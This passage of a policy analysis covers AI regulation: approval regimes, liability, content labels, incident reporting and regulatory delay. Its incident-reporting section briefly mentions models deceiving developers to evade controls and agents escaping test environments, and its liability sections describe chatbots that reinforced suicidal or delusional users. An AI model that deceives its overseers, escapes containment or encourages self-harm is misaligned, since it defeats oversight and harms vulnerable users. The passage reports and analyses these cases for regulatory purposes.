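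This objection defeats any licence that declares a model safe in general. It is weaker against a licence based on a few specific questions, such as whether the model can help a novice make a known virus or can complete a simulated network intrusion on its own. Tests can prove a danger more easily than they can rule one out, so an authority can rely on test results more when refusing permission than when granting it. Officials would still need emergency powers for dangers that nobody tested for.

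Even tests that work may also come too late. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its models' break-ins, far longer than any reasonable waiting period. Staged release helps by allowing time to watch real use by a small group, as the limited launch of GPT-5.6 did for OpenAI and the government. An approval law could openly require that stage instead of leaving it to a private request.

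The third premise has a funding problem. CAISI's appropriation is $15 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Apollo's study at OpenAI took six people four months, or two person-years. If fifty models a year needed reviews of that size, the government would need 100 evaluators. At $300,000 each for pay and overheads, they would cost $30 million a year, twice CAISI's appropriation, excluding computing time.

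The FRONTIER Act's new office would have other duties, including licensing verifiers, reviewing every incident report, checking who the law covers and advising on emergency orders, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An approval system would add a queue of companies losing money every day they waited.

A better-funded agency could manage this, and thirty million dollars is little compared with the cost of one frontier model. Developers could pay for it through fees. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that CAISI has consistently produced rigorous evaluations despite underinvestment, which suggests that lack of money is a bigger obstacle than lack of competence. More money would not remove political pressure, though. An agency with excellent virologists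 could still favour the president's friends, so it needs published criteria and written reasons for its decisions as much as it needs staff.

The fourth premise depends on what people lose while they wait. During a 30-day review, customers keep the model they already have, so they lose only the improvement. If the improvement is worth $6 billion a year, the delay costs about $500 million. The review would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $16 trillion disaster on the scale of Covid-19 by one in 32,000. A six-month review would have to lower it by about one in 5,300.

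Nobody knows whether a review would achieve either. For a model that helps people plan holidays, a review would reduce risk by almost nothing, so the whole delay would be wasted. Requiring approval makes much more sense for models that have already done worryingly well in a preliminary test. Delay can also have benefits, such as the head start that defenders got when Anthropic restricted Mythos.

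Officials may not weigh the risk of approving a harmful model against the loss from delaying a useful one well. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will face a congressional hearing, but one who delays a useful model will seldom hear from the people it would have helped. Over time, this makes officials too cautious. Large companies can withstand the delays more easily than small ones, which may be one reason OpenAI's chief executive was comfortable asking the Senate for licensing in 2023.

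A deadline for the agency's decision would protect developers from endless delay, but if a missed deadline counted as approval, an understaffed agency would end up approving dangerous models. Legislators could instead let the developer release the model to a limited group when the deadline passed. The developer would earn some revenue and gather evidence about the model, while the wider public would still be protected.

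Supporters of early action warn about the consequences of doing nothing. Senator Adam Schiff, the MONITOR Act's sponsor, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves. The coalition behind the September letter that ARI published wants models examined more before both internal and external deployment. These are good arguments for compulsory rules, but they do not show that the rules must include approval, because audits and emergency orders would also have ended self-regulation.

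The four premises support requiring approval in a fairly small set of cases. The argument is strongest where a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that has shown serious ability in biology or hacking, because the harm is permanent, testers know what to look for and few models qualify. It is much weaker for routine updates to an online service, which an official can suspend if something goes wrong.

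### Medicines and aircraft

People who favour licensing often compare AI with medicines. In *Safe before Sale* (2023), a report for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop drew lessons from the FDA, which makes the manufacturer produce the evidence and reviews it at several stages. The comparison is good on this point because, without the FDA's demand for data, nobody would have had a commercial reason to run many of the trials that doctors now depend on.

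The case for requiring approval before release is in one respect stronger for AI models than for drugs. A risky drug mostly endangers the patient who takes it, and she can refuse it, whereas an epidemic that a model helped to start would kill people who never agreed to the risk.

The comparison with drug approval is weaker in other respects. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, so a trial can measure whether patients with that condition get better. A general-purpose model has no single intended use to test. Researchers can also give a drug to several thousand people and expect the next million to respond in much the same way, because human bodies don't change much from year to year. Tests of a model are a less reliable guide to what happens after release, because some users try to make it do harm and learn from one another.

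Drug approval is also a warning about delay. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans fell by more than half after the 1962 law, without clear evidence that the remaining ones worked better. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Still, legislators who cite thalidomide as a reason to require approval should also consider the patients who waited for useful drugs.

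Aircraft are a better comparison for the power to withdraw a model after release. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each design and can ground every plane of that type if a fault appears, because it knows who owns the planes and where they are. A regulator could likewise find and withdraw a model that runs only on its developer's own machines, but not every downloaded copy of a model's weights.

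Aircraft engineers can calculate the greatest load they expect a wing to meet in service, and American rules require the structure to withstand one and a half times that load. AI developers have no theory that gives a similar margin of safety for a model. Certifying a new aircraft type can take five years or more, by which time a model would be several generations out of date.

Even with this knowledge, a regulator can approve an unsafe product. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second, later than many other countries did. An AI regulator that relied mostly on developers' test results could make the same mistake. The regulator would also need to be willing to suspend a model it had approved.

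### Constitutional objections in the United States

A developer challenging a licensing law would probably argue first that it violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, orders that block speech before it happens, and a rule against releasing a model without permission can look like one. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the developer wants to release.

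The free-speech objection to requiring permission is strongest for a research paper or for source code, the instructions that programmers write. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court held that the program was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, and the government relaxed the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

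That reasoning is harder to apply to model weights, which are billions of numbers that no programmer can read for ideas and that people download mainly to run. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against publishing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court that followed *Corley* would ask whether a rule on weights served a substantial public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A narrow rule about models that can attack power grids would have a good chance of passing that test, much better than a ban on publishing all large models would.

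Online chatbots raise a different question because their answers look like speech, even if no person wrote them. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared at that early stage of the case to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A company could also invoke its users' right to receive information.

The reason for a restriction matters as much as what is restricted. Officials who refuse a licence because a model can write working attack software are responding to what the software does, but they come much closer to censorship if they refuse because the model is too persuasive about politics. An American approval law would therefore be safer if it covered a short list of physical and computer dangers rather than the European code's "harmful manipulation". Secret licence conditions are dangerous for the same reason. The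 Center for American Progress fears that officials could demand changes to a model's political content in exchange for permission without the public knowing.

A court could decide a close case on procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censorship boards to carry the burden of proof and to get their decisions before a judge quickly. Section 8 puts the burden on the Secretary but delays most court review until a final order. It makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. A developer that claims only that a particular order suppressed its speech might not fit that exception. The government could reply that *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) exempted permit systems that ignore the content of speech from the *Freedman* requirements. Allowing a judge to review provisional orders within about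 a week would make this argument largely unnecessary.

The Constitution also entitles a company to due process, which normally means a hearing before the government takes away something valuable. Courts allow exceptions in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, with a hearing afterwards. However, mine owners who asked for temporary relief were entitled to an answer within five days, while a developer under Section 8 could wait 30 days for a hearing decision.

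The informal system of 2026 is also open to objection under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Deciding which frontier models Americans may use is plausibly such a decision, and Congress did not write the export laws with that in mind. The government would answer that those laws give it wide powers over national security. A statute such as the MONITOR Act would remove this objection, because Congress itself would have required approval, but a developer could still object on free speech and due process grounds.

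## Duties and liability after release

An authority that approves a model cannot know what other companies will build on it or who will use their products. The same model can draft letters for an accountant and play the boyfriend of a 14-year-old girl. Rules about these uses therefore have to apply after release, and often to the deployer rather than the developer. Legislators have mainly tried labels on AI-made content, bans or limits on certain uses, incident reporting, and liability for harm.

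### Labels on AI-made content

A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a video. Anyone can crop it out. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content that software can detect but people don't notice. A signed record of origin is attached to a file and lists which program made the file and how people edited it. Its cryptographic signature exposes tampering. Many camera makers and AI companies use a shared format for these records, called Content Credentials. The records are hard to forge, but a screenshot copies the picture without them.

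In text, a watermark has to hide in the choice of words. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software secretly sorts the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured fragments before each step and nudges the model towards the favoured ones. A detector that knows the sorting rule counts them. If half the vocabulary is favoured at each step, and *g* of a text's *T* fragments are favoured ones, the score is

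*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) ÷ √(*T*/4).

A text of 200 fragments, 140 of them favoured, scores about 5.7, which unmarked text would reach by chance roughly once in 100 million times. If a student rewords half the text, the number of favoured fragments falls to about 120 and the score to 2.8. Unmarked text reaches that score about once in 400 times, so a university that accepted it as proof would wrongly accuse more than 200 of every 100,000 honest students.

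Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Deepfakes must carry a visible label, and AI-made content must carry a machine-readable mark. Companies whose products were already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026). A voluntary code explains how to comply, and Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can impose common rules instead.

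China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. A company that generates content must put a notice on it and record its origin in the file. Social media platforms must check for that record when someone uploads the file, and warn viewers that the content is or may be AI-generated. A user can ask for a copy without the visible notice, but then becomes responsible for labelling it. The company must keep a log for at least six months.

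The Chinese duty on platforms addresses a weak point, because platforms lose or ignore many marks. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a notice in the video's description. Many generators also did not adequately mark their output. *Missing the Mark* (2025), by Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig, examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them. Both tests took place before the European duty applied, so they provide a baseline but do not measure its effect.

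Good watermarks survive ordinary editing, but a determined attacker can remove them. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues (2023) added noise to marked images, then used another model to reconstruct them. This removed 93 to 99% of the marks made with one resilient method, whereas ordinary changes, such as compressing the file, removed at most 3%. In *UnMarker* (2025), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner attacked several kinds of watermark without knowing how they worked, and cut detection of the most robust kind to 43%. A fraudster can also avoid watermarks by using an open-weight model that doesn't add them.

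Labels therefore work best on content from people who aren't trying to deceive. Their effect on viewers is also limited. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments shifted opinions by about ten percentage points on average, and telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference. If people get used to labels, they may also trust unlabelled fakes more. Signed records can help with that if news agencies use them to prove that their photographs are real, because the agencies then have a reason to keep the records attached.

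### The ban on nudification apps

Labels do little for victims of sexual deepfakes, because the people who share the pictures may already know they are fake. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned marketing or using an AI system to show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or to show the person in a sexual act, without that person's explicit agreement. The ban covers realistic pictures, video and sound, and a parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

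The law has to reach apps built for this purpose without banning every image editor. Its text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), therefore prohibits a product on either of two grounds. The first is that the company intends it to make such material. The second is that users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical changes, and the company lacks adequate safeguards. A general chatbot like Grok, which edited images to undress people on request in January, could be prohibited on the second ground. Users break the law only if they use a system in order to make such material, so accidental results don't count.

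The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on complaints. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or make it sufficiently unlikely. In April, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin non-profit, warned that a ban could go too far, particularly for open-source AI, and asked legislators to exempt systems with adequate safeguards. The final text largely does this, but companies still have to guess what "adequate" means. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

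*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites' main effort to comply seemed to be a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent. To avoid harming anyone, the journalists tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This doesn't strictly prove a breach, since an invented person is not identifiable, but a site that requires only a ticked box cannot tell whether the person in a picture is real.

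One morning is too short to show much about whether a ban will work in the long run. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, which regulators can compare with next year's figure. The only site that seemed to have been taken down operated under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), so the ban may work faster on companies inside the EU than outside it.

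Enforcement is also split between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and those built into the largest platforms, so it would handle a case like Grok. Small nudification sites that run on someone else's model fall mostly to national authorities. Austria had not named one by the first day, according to its Green party (Grüne, 2026), while Ireland's had existed for five months.

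Regulators may do better by acting against the companies that the sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites still used services from Google and the internet company Cloudflare, and that at least two sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such tools from spreading. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) proposes going further by making app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars check their customers.

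Their October audit searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, 46 of whom were women. That count includes members whose names appeared only in leftover search results or beside a link to a nudification tool. The audit found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. The researchers point out that American and British rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. A ban on nudification apps does not remove images that already exist, so victims need both a ban and a removal deadline.

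### Chatbots that minors use

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, but not customer-service bots or most video game characters. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

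The word "knows" weakens the law because an operator has fewer duties if it avoids finding out a user's real age, and a 13-year-old can enter a false birth date. Another Californian law, AB 1043, should make it harder for operators to claim ignorance from January 2027, when it will require operating systems and app stores to pass a user's age bracket to apps. But a child using a parent's account will still look like an adult.

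There is no good evidence yet on whether SB 243 protects anyone. Operators' first annual reports to the state, due in July 2027, will count crisis referrals, but that number could rise either because more teenagers are in distress or because the software detects distress better. The reminders that the chatbot is software seem the least promising part of the law, since a teenager who has downloaded an AI companion already knows this. The crisis procedure addresses a more serious failure, in which a chatbot keeps a suicidal child talking.

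Some members of Congress want to ban minors from companion apps. U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, includes such a ban. Character.AI voluntarily stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. A ban is easier to explain than a list of safeguards, but it requires age checks, which adults have to pass too. Teenagers may also move to a general chatbot that will play the same role if they ask.

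### Duties of care

A rule like the three-hour reminder covers only the dangers that legislators thought of. A duty of care is broader because it requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harm it could foresee, and a regulator or court decides what was reasonable.

Section 101 of Blackburn's draft would place such a duty on every chatbot developer. It covers harm to users that the developer could have foreseen and that the chatbot's design or operation contributed to. The Federal Trade Commission would write minimum safeguards and enforce the duty, and state attorneys general could sue for damages on behalf of residents. The sentence that lets attorneys general act needs repair because it refers to a "covered platform", while the duty binds a "developer".

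In September, Senate leaders were discussing a quite different duty under the same name. According to Stan, it would require companies to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would apply only to the most advanced models. A companion app that drove ten teenagers to suicide could violate Blackburn's duty but would almost certainly fall outside the leaders' version. Because Blackburn's duty protects users, it would almost certainly not cover a model that helped someone attack a power grid, where most of the people who lost power would never have used the model. The leaders' version could cover that case.

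Critics object that nobody can say in advance what reasonable care requires for a product this new. Blackburn's draft partly addresses this by having the commission write minimum safeguards. Courts have applied similar duties to doctors and carmakers for decades, and what those duties require became clearer as cases accumulated. But that process takes years, and a small company may not be able to afford to litigate a test case.

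### Who must report an incident, and how fast

A regulator can correct a rule only if it hears about failures. Four sets of rules require or would require frontier developers to report them.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | EU code of practice for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk |
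| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The Commission's AI Office |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No shorter deadline | No separate deadline |
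| Reportable without injury or damage | Deceiving the developer to get round its controls, if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk | The same | The same, plus unauthorised access to weights and loss of control | Theft of model weights |

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that the two states define a critical safety incident identically but start the reporting period at different points. New York's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot extend the deadline by delaying its conclusion. California's 15 days run from discovery. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

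The events that trigger a report matter more than the deadlines for filing it. SB 53 and RAISE require companies to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. By then, a report is too late to help other companies protect themselves. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report the theft even if nobody was hurt. It would also cover an agent that escapes a test environment without doing damage, if that counts as loss of control.

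If the reporting threshold is low, companies may send hundreds of trivial reports that bury the important ones. The regulator could limit this by accepting a one-line notice for minor cases. A short deadline also achieves little if the company doesn't know what its models are doing. For the break-in that Anthropic took seven months to discover, a 72-hour rule would still have produced a report about seven months after the event.

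Someone also needs to investigate the reports. The FRONTIER text requires them to include only a few facts, such as the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and leaves further detail to later regulation. It gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents about an incident. American aviation separates reporting from investigation. Pilots who report their own unintended mistakes within ten days usually escape a penalty, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can compel evidence. The government created a similar body for hacking, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but did not establish it by statute. The Trump administration dissolved it in January 2025, during an investigation.

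None of the four systems requires a report from the company that runs a companion app, unless it also trained the model. Yet such a company is likely to be the first to learn that a user has been harmed.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

The government learns from reports what went wrong, but a victim usually has to sue to get compensation. The result depends on what the law requires her to prove.

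In a negligence case, she must show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her harm. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost *B* is lower than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a $1 million safeguard would remove a 10% chance of a $50 million harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so leaving out the safeguard is negligent.

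Product liability concerns the product rather than the company's conduct, so the victim must show that a defect in the product harmed her. The defect may be a flawed design, a mistake in making a particular item, or a missing warning. For design defects, many American courts ask whether a safer alternative was available, which makes the test similar to negligence. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm its activity causes even if it was careful and nothing was defective. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

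Negligence is hard to prove against an AI developer because the evidence is in the developer's training records, and even its own engineers may be unable to explain why the model acted as it did. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule, under which a case should go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model does something closely resembling a crime or clearly fails to perform as safely as people may expect. The rule seems fair for an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, but it helps less when a chatbot gives bad advice that a human friend might also have given.

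The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state law that would go further and make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes the strongest objection to strict liability as the concern that it would discourage innovation, and answers that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That answer is incomplete because a developer collects only part of the benefit its model brings to society. For example, a patient cured by an AI-designed drug does not pay the developer what her life is worth. If the developer has to pay for all of the harm, it may hold back some models whose benefits exceed their harms. The objection is weaker if strict liability covers only catastrophes, where victims are least able to protect themselves.

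A 2025 bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee would also treat AI as a product. But it defines a "deployer" as anyone who operates an AI system for personal or commercial use, which, read literally, includes a teenager using a chatbot on her phone.

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI draft would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would help a company if someone else's agent damaged its computers, since the company has no contract with the developer and cannot see what the agent was told. It probably would not help the agent's own user.

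In Europe, a revised product liability directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. An app already on sale by that date stays under the old rules, but an update that changes it substantially could bring it under the new ones.

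### Lawsuits over users' deaths

American families have sued chatbot companies under existing law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and those of several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

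In the Raine family's case, OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the boy had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times. If both sides' accounts are accurate, the software repeatedly detected the danger, but its advice did not avert it. The legal question is then whether a reasonable company would have ended the conversation or called in a human.

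Another case involves a victim who was not the user. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. Adams was a third party in the ordinary sense, but the SAFE AI rule probably would not cover her because the model did not act against her in the way an AI agent acts against a computer it attacks.

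### When the threat of damages works

As an article in Lawfare argues, the prospect of damages or a costly settlement can lead developers to adopt safer practices without waiting for Congress to create a regulator. The effect depends on what the company expects to pay. In the example above, a $1 million safeguard prevents $5 million of expected harm. If victims always win and collect in full, the company saves $4 million by installing the safeguard. If they can prove their case only one time in ten, expected damages are $500,000, and a company that cares only about money will leave the safeguard out. Such a company will also leave it out if it owns only $2 million, because a 10% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $200,000.

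Causation can defeat every claim even when the harm is certain. Suppose 200 users of a chatbot would have killed themselves in a given year without it, and 300 do. The chatbot has caused 100 deaths, but nobody knows which. American civil courts normally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If the product multiplies the risk by *R*, the probability that it caused a particular death is

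(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*,

which here is one third. All 300 families lose if they have only statistics, and the company pays nothing. If the chatbot had tripled the risk, the probability would be two thirds, and every family could win, including those whose relative would have died anyway. Chat logs can show that one death was different from the rest, which is why access to them matters so much in these cases.

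Harm spread thinly across many people produces few lawsuits. If an AI sales agent tricks a million people out of $20 each, the total is $20 million, but no individual will hire a lawyer. The victims could sue together in a class action, unless they accepted terms requiring private arbitration. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill (2026) would bar forced arbitration and allow class actions. Job applicants rejected because of a biased AI score are even less likely to sue, since they cannot detect the bias. Regulators who can demand data are better placed to deal with that kind of harm.

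Liability can also discourage companies from researching the harms of their own products, because victims' lawyers will ask for any study showing, for example, that a chatbot harms teenagers. Compulsory testing and incident reports reduce companies' incentive to avoid such research.

### Who pays when a companion app harms a child?

Suppose a California company with 12 employees sells a companion app built on a large developer's model. The company has instructed the chatbot to stay affectionate and keep users engaged. A 15-year-old girl signs up with a false birth date and often mentions her school. Over two months, the chatbot comes to agree with her that hurting herself makes sense. She attempts suicide and survives with permanent injuries.

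| Rule | The app company | The large developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Owed a crisis procedure. Owed the duties for minors only if it knew her age | Probably nothing, since it did not operate the app |
| SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act | No incident report | No incident report, since this was neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control |
| Blackburn's duty of care | Reasonable care in designing and running the chatbot | Unclear, because it made the model and not the app |
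| SAFE AI's liability rule | Nothing as a deployer | Probably nothing, since she was a user |
| The same events in the EU | Had to disclose that the chatbot was AI | Might owe a report of serious harm to health, if it learned of the case |

The app company probably failed to take reasonable care, since her messages suggested her age and its own instructions made the danger worse. The case against the developer depends on where the fault lay. American courts generally hold the maker of a component liable if the component was defective, or if the maker played a substantial part in building it into the product. If the model gives in to suicidal users in many different apps, it looks defective. If it does so only under this company's instructions, the developer has a good defence, unless it knew about the instructions and allowed them.

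Say her losses come to $5 million, of which $1 million is for medical care and lost earnings and $4 million for suffering. The company has $300,000, and its insurance excludes harm from generative AI, an exclusion that American insurers began to adopt in 2026. A jury assigns 70% of the fault to the company and 30% to the developer.

| Court's finding | Developer pays | Company pays | She receives |
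|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company was careless | Nothing | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Both were careless | $2.2 million | $0.3 million | $2.5 million |
| The model was a defective product | $4.7 million | $0.3 million | $5 million |

The middle row applies a Californian rule under which each careless defendant may have to pay all of the financial losses but only its own share of the damages for suffering. The developer therefore pays $1 million plus 30% of $4 million. If a defective product caused the injury, California normally makes every business in the product's supply chain liable for the whole amount. The developer could then seek the company's share from it, but the company has nothing left.

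The developer's contract may also require the app company to cover any damages the developer owes. That does not reduce what the girl can claim from the developer, but it could bankrupt the smaller company. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), on product liability, would void such clauses. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had changed the model substantially and unforeseeably. An instruction to be affectionate would hardly qualify as such a change, since companionship is a common use of these models. It is harder to decide whether a developer should be liable for changes others make to weights it has published.

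The size of the last payment would change how developers choose their customers. A developer that expected to pay $4.7 million for a 12-person company's mistake would probably ask for proof of age checks and insurance before letting the company build a companion app, and might refuse small companies altogether.

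## Rules that keep up with fast-moving models, and limits on their speed

Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI took 15 months to settle, and laws usually take longer. Legislators who write rules for generative AI face two timing problems, and fixing one can make the other worse.

Companies release new models every few months, while a bill can take years to pass and more years to take effect. Faster lawmaking would not solve a second problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma. David Collingridge, a British academic, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst thing about motor cars was the dust they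 raised from untarred roads.

Regulation of sexual deepfakes has mostly been too slow. Everyone could see in January 2026 that Grok was making them from photographs, but the EU's ban took effect 11 months later. The main obstacle to regulating emotional dependence on chatbots is that nobody knows how years of talking to an AI companion affect a teenager, and legislators would not have found out by acting sooner.

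Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI, that favours offering a model as an online service over publishing its weights. It also favours laws that officials can easily amend, though such laws make it harder for companies to plan.

### How much models change while a law waits

In November 2026 METR reported that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, most of them in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If the trend continues, that length grows over *t* months by a factor of

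2^(*t* ÷ 3.6).

Hashim and colleagues report the SAFE AI draft's 18-month delay. Over 18 months, the length of tasks that the best public models can manage would double five times, increasing by a factor of 32. Those models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours in November, so the limit 18 months later would be 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

The rate might not last. In its first study of the subject, in 2025, METR found a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years. The table compares the two rates, using delays from the SAFE AI draft and the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

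| Legal step | Delay | Growth if length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER: deadline for the main regulations | 180 days | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| FRONTIER: review of the rules on safety frameworks | 1 year | 10 times | 3 times |
| SAFE AI: start of most measures | 18 months | 32 times | 6 times |
| FRONTIER: review of who the law covers | 2 years | 100 times | 11 times |

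On another measure, an index that combines many tests, the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

These figures show how quickly a description of "current" models goes out of date, but they don't measure danger. A model that can work 32 times as long is not 32 times as dangerous, and one that succeeds half the time may be useless to a hospital but good enough for a criminal who can keep trying. Software tasks with clear answers may also differ from most work. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that METR's longer tasks tend to need more specialised knowledge, so the measure mixes endurance with expertise.

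Some harms depend little on the trend. A small, old model can score job applicants unfairly, and an 18-month delay lets the unfair scoring continue but doesn't make it 32 times worse.

### Europe's two delays

Lawmakers' ignorance of future models and their slowness have both caused problems for the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as choosing whom to hire. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later and had no single intended use, so negotiators added duties for general-purpose models. The drafters had not foreseen such a system, and in this case slowness helped them, because a quicker legislature would have finished the law before ChatGPT existed and then had to reopen it.

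The second delay affected the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the same amendment that banned nudification apps, came into force six days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed duties for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, to August 2028.

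There were good reasons for the postponement. The standards bodies had missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for finishing the official European standards. A company that follows such a standard can presume that it complies with the part of the law that the standard covers. Without standards, a small firm selling recruitment software would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, even if it paid a consultant. Several governments had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules.

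But job applicants go without the protections for another 16 months. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems, some of them for years. Companies that prepared on time spent money their competitors saved, and may not prepare so early next time.

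Legislators had a strong case for delaying requirements that depend on technical detail, such as how to test accuracy, but a much weaker case for delaying simple duties. An employer does not need a European standard to keep records or to make sure that a person can overrule the software, so those duties could have started on time.

The Commission first proposed linking the start of the rules to the completion of the standards, with a final deadline in case the standards were never finished. Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates are cruder but harder to exploit, because the experts who write standards often work for companies that benefit from delay.

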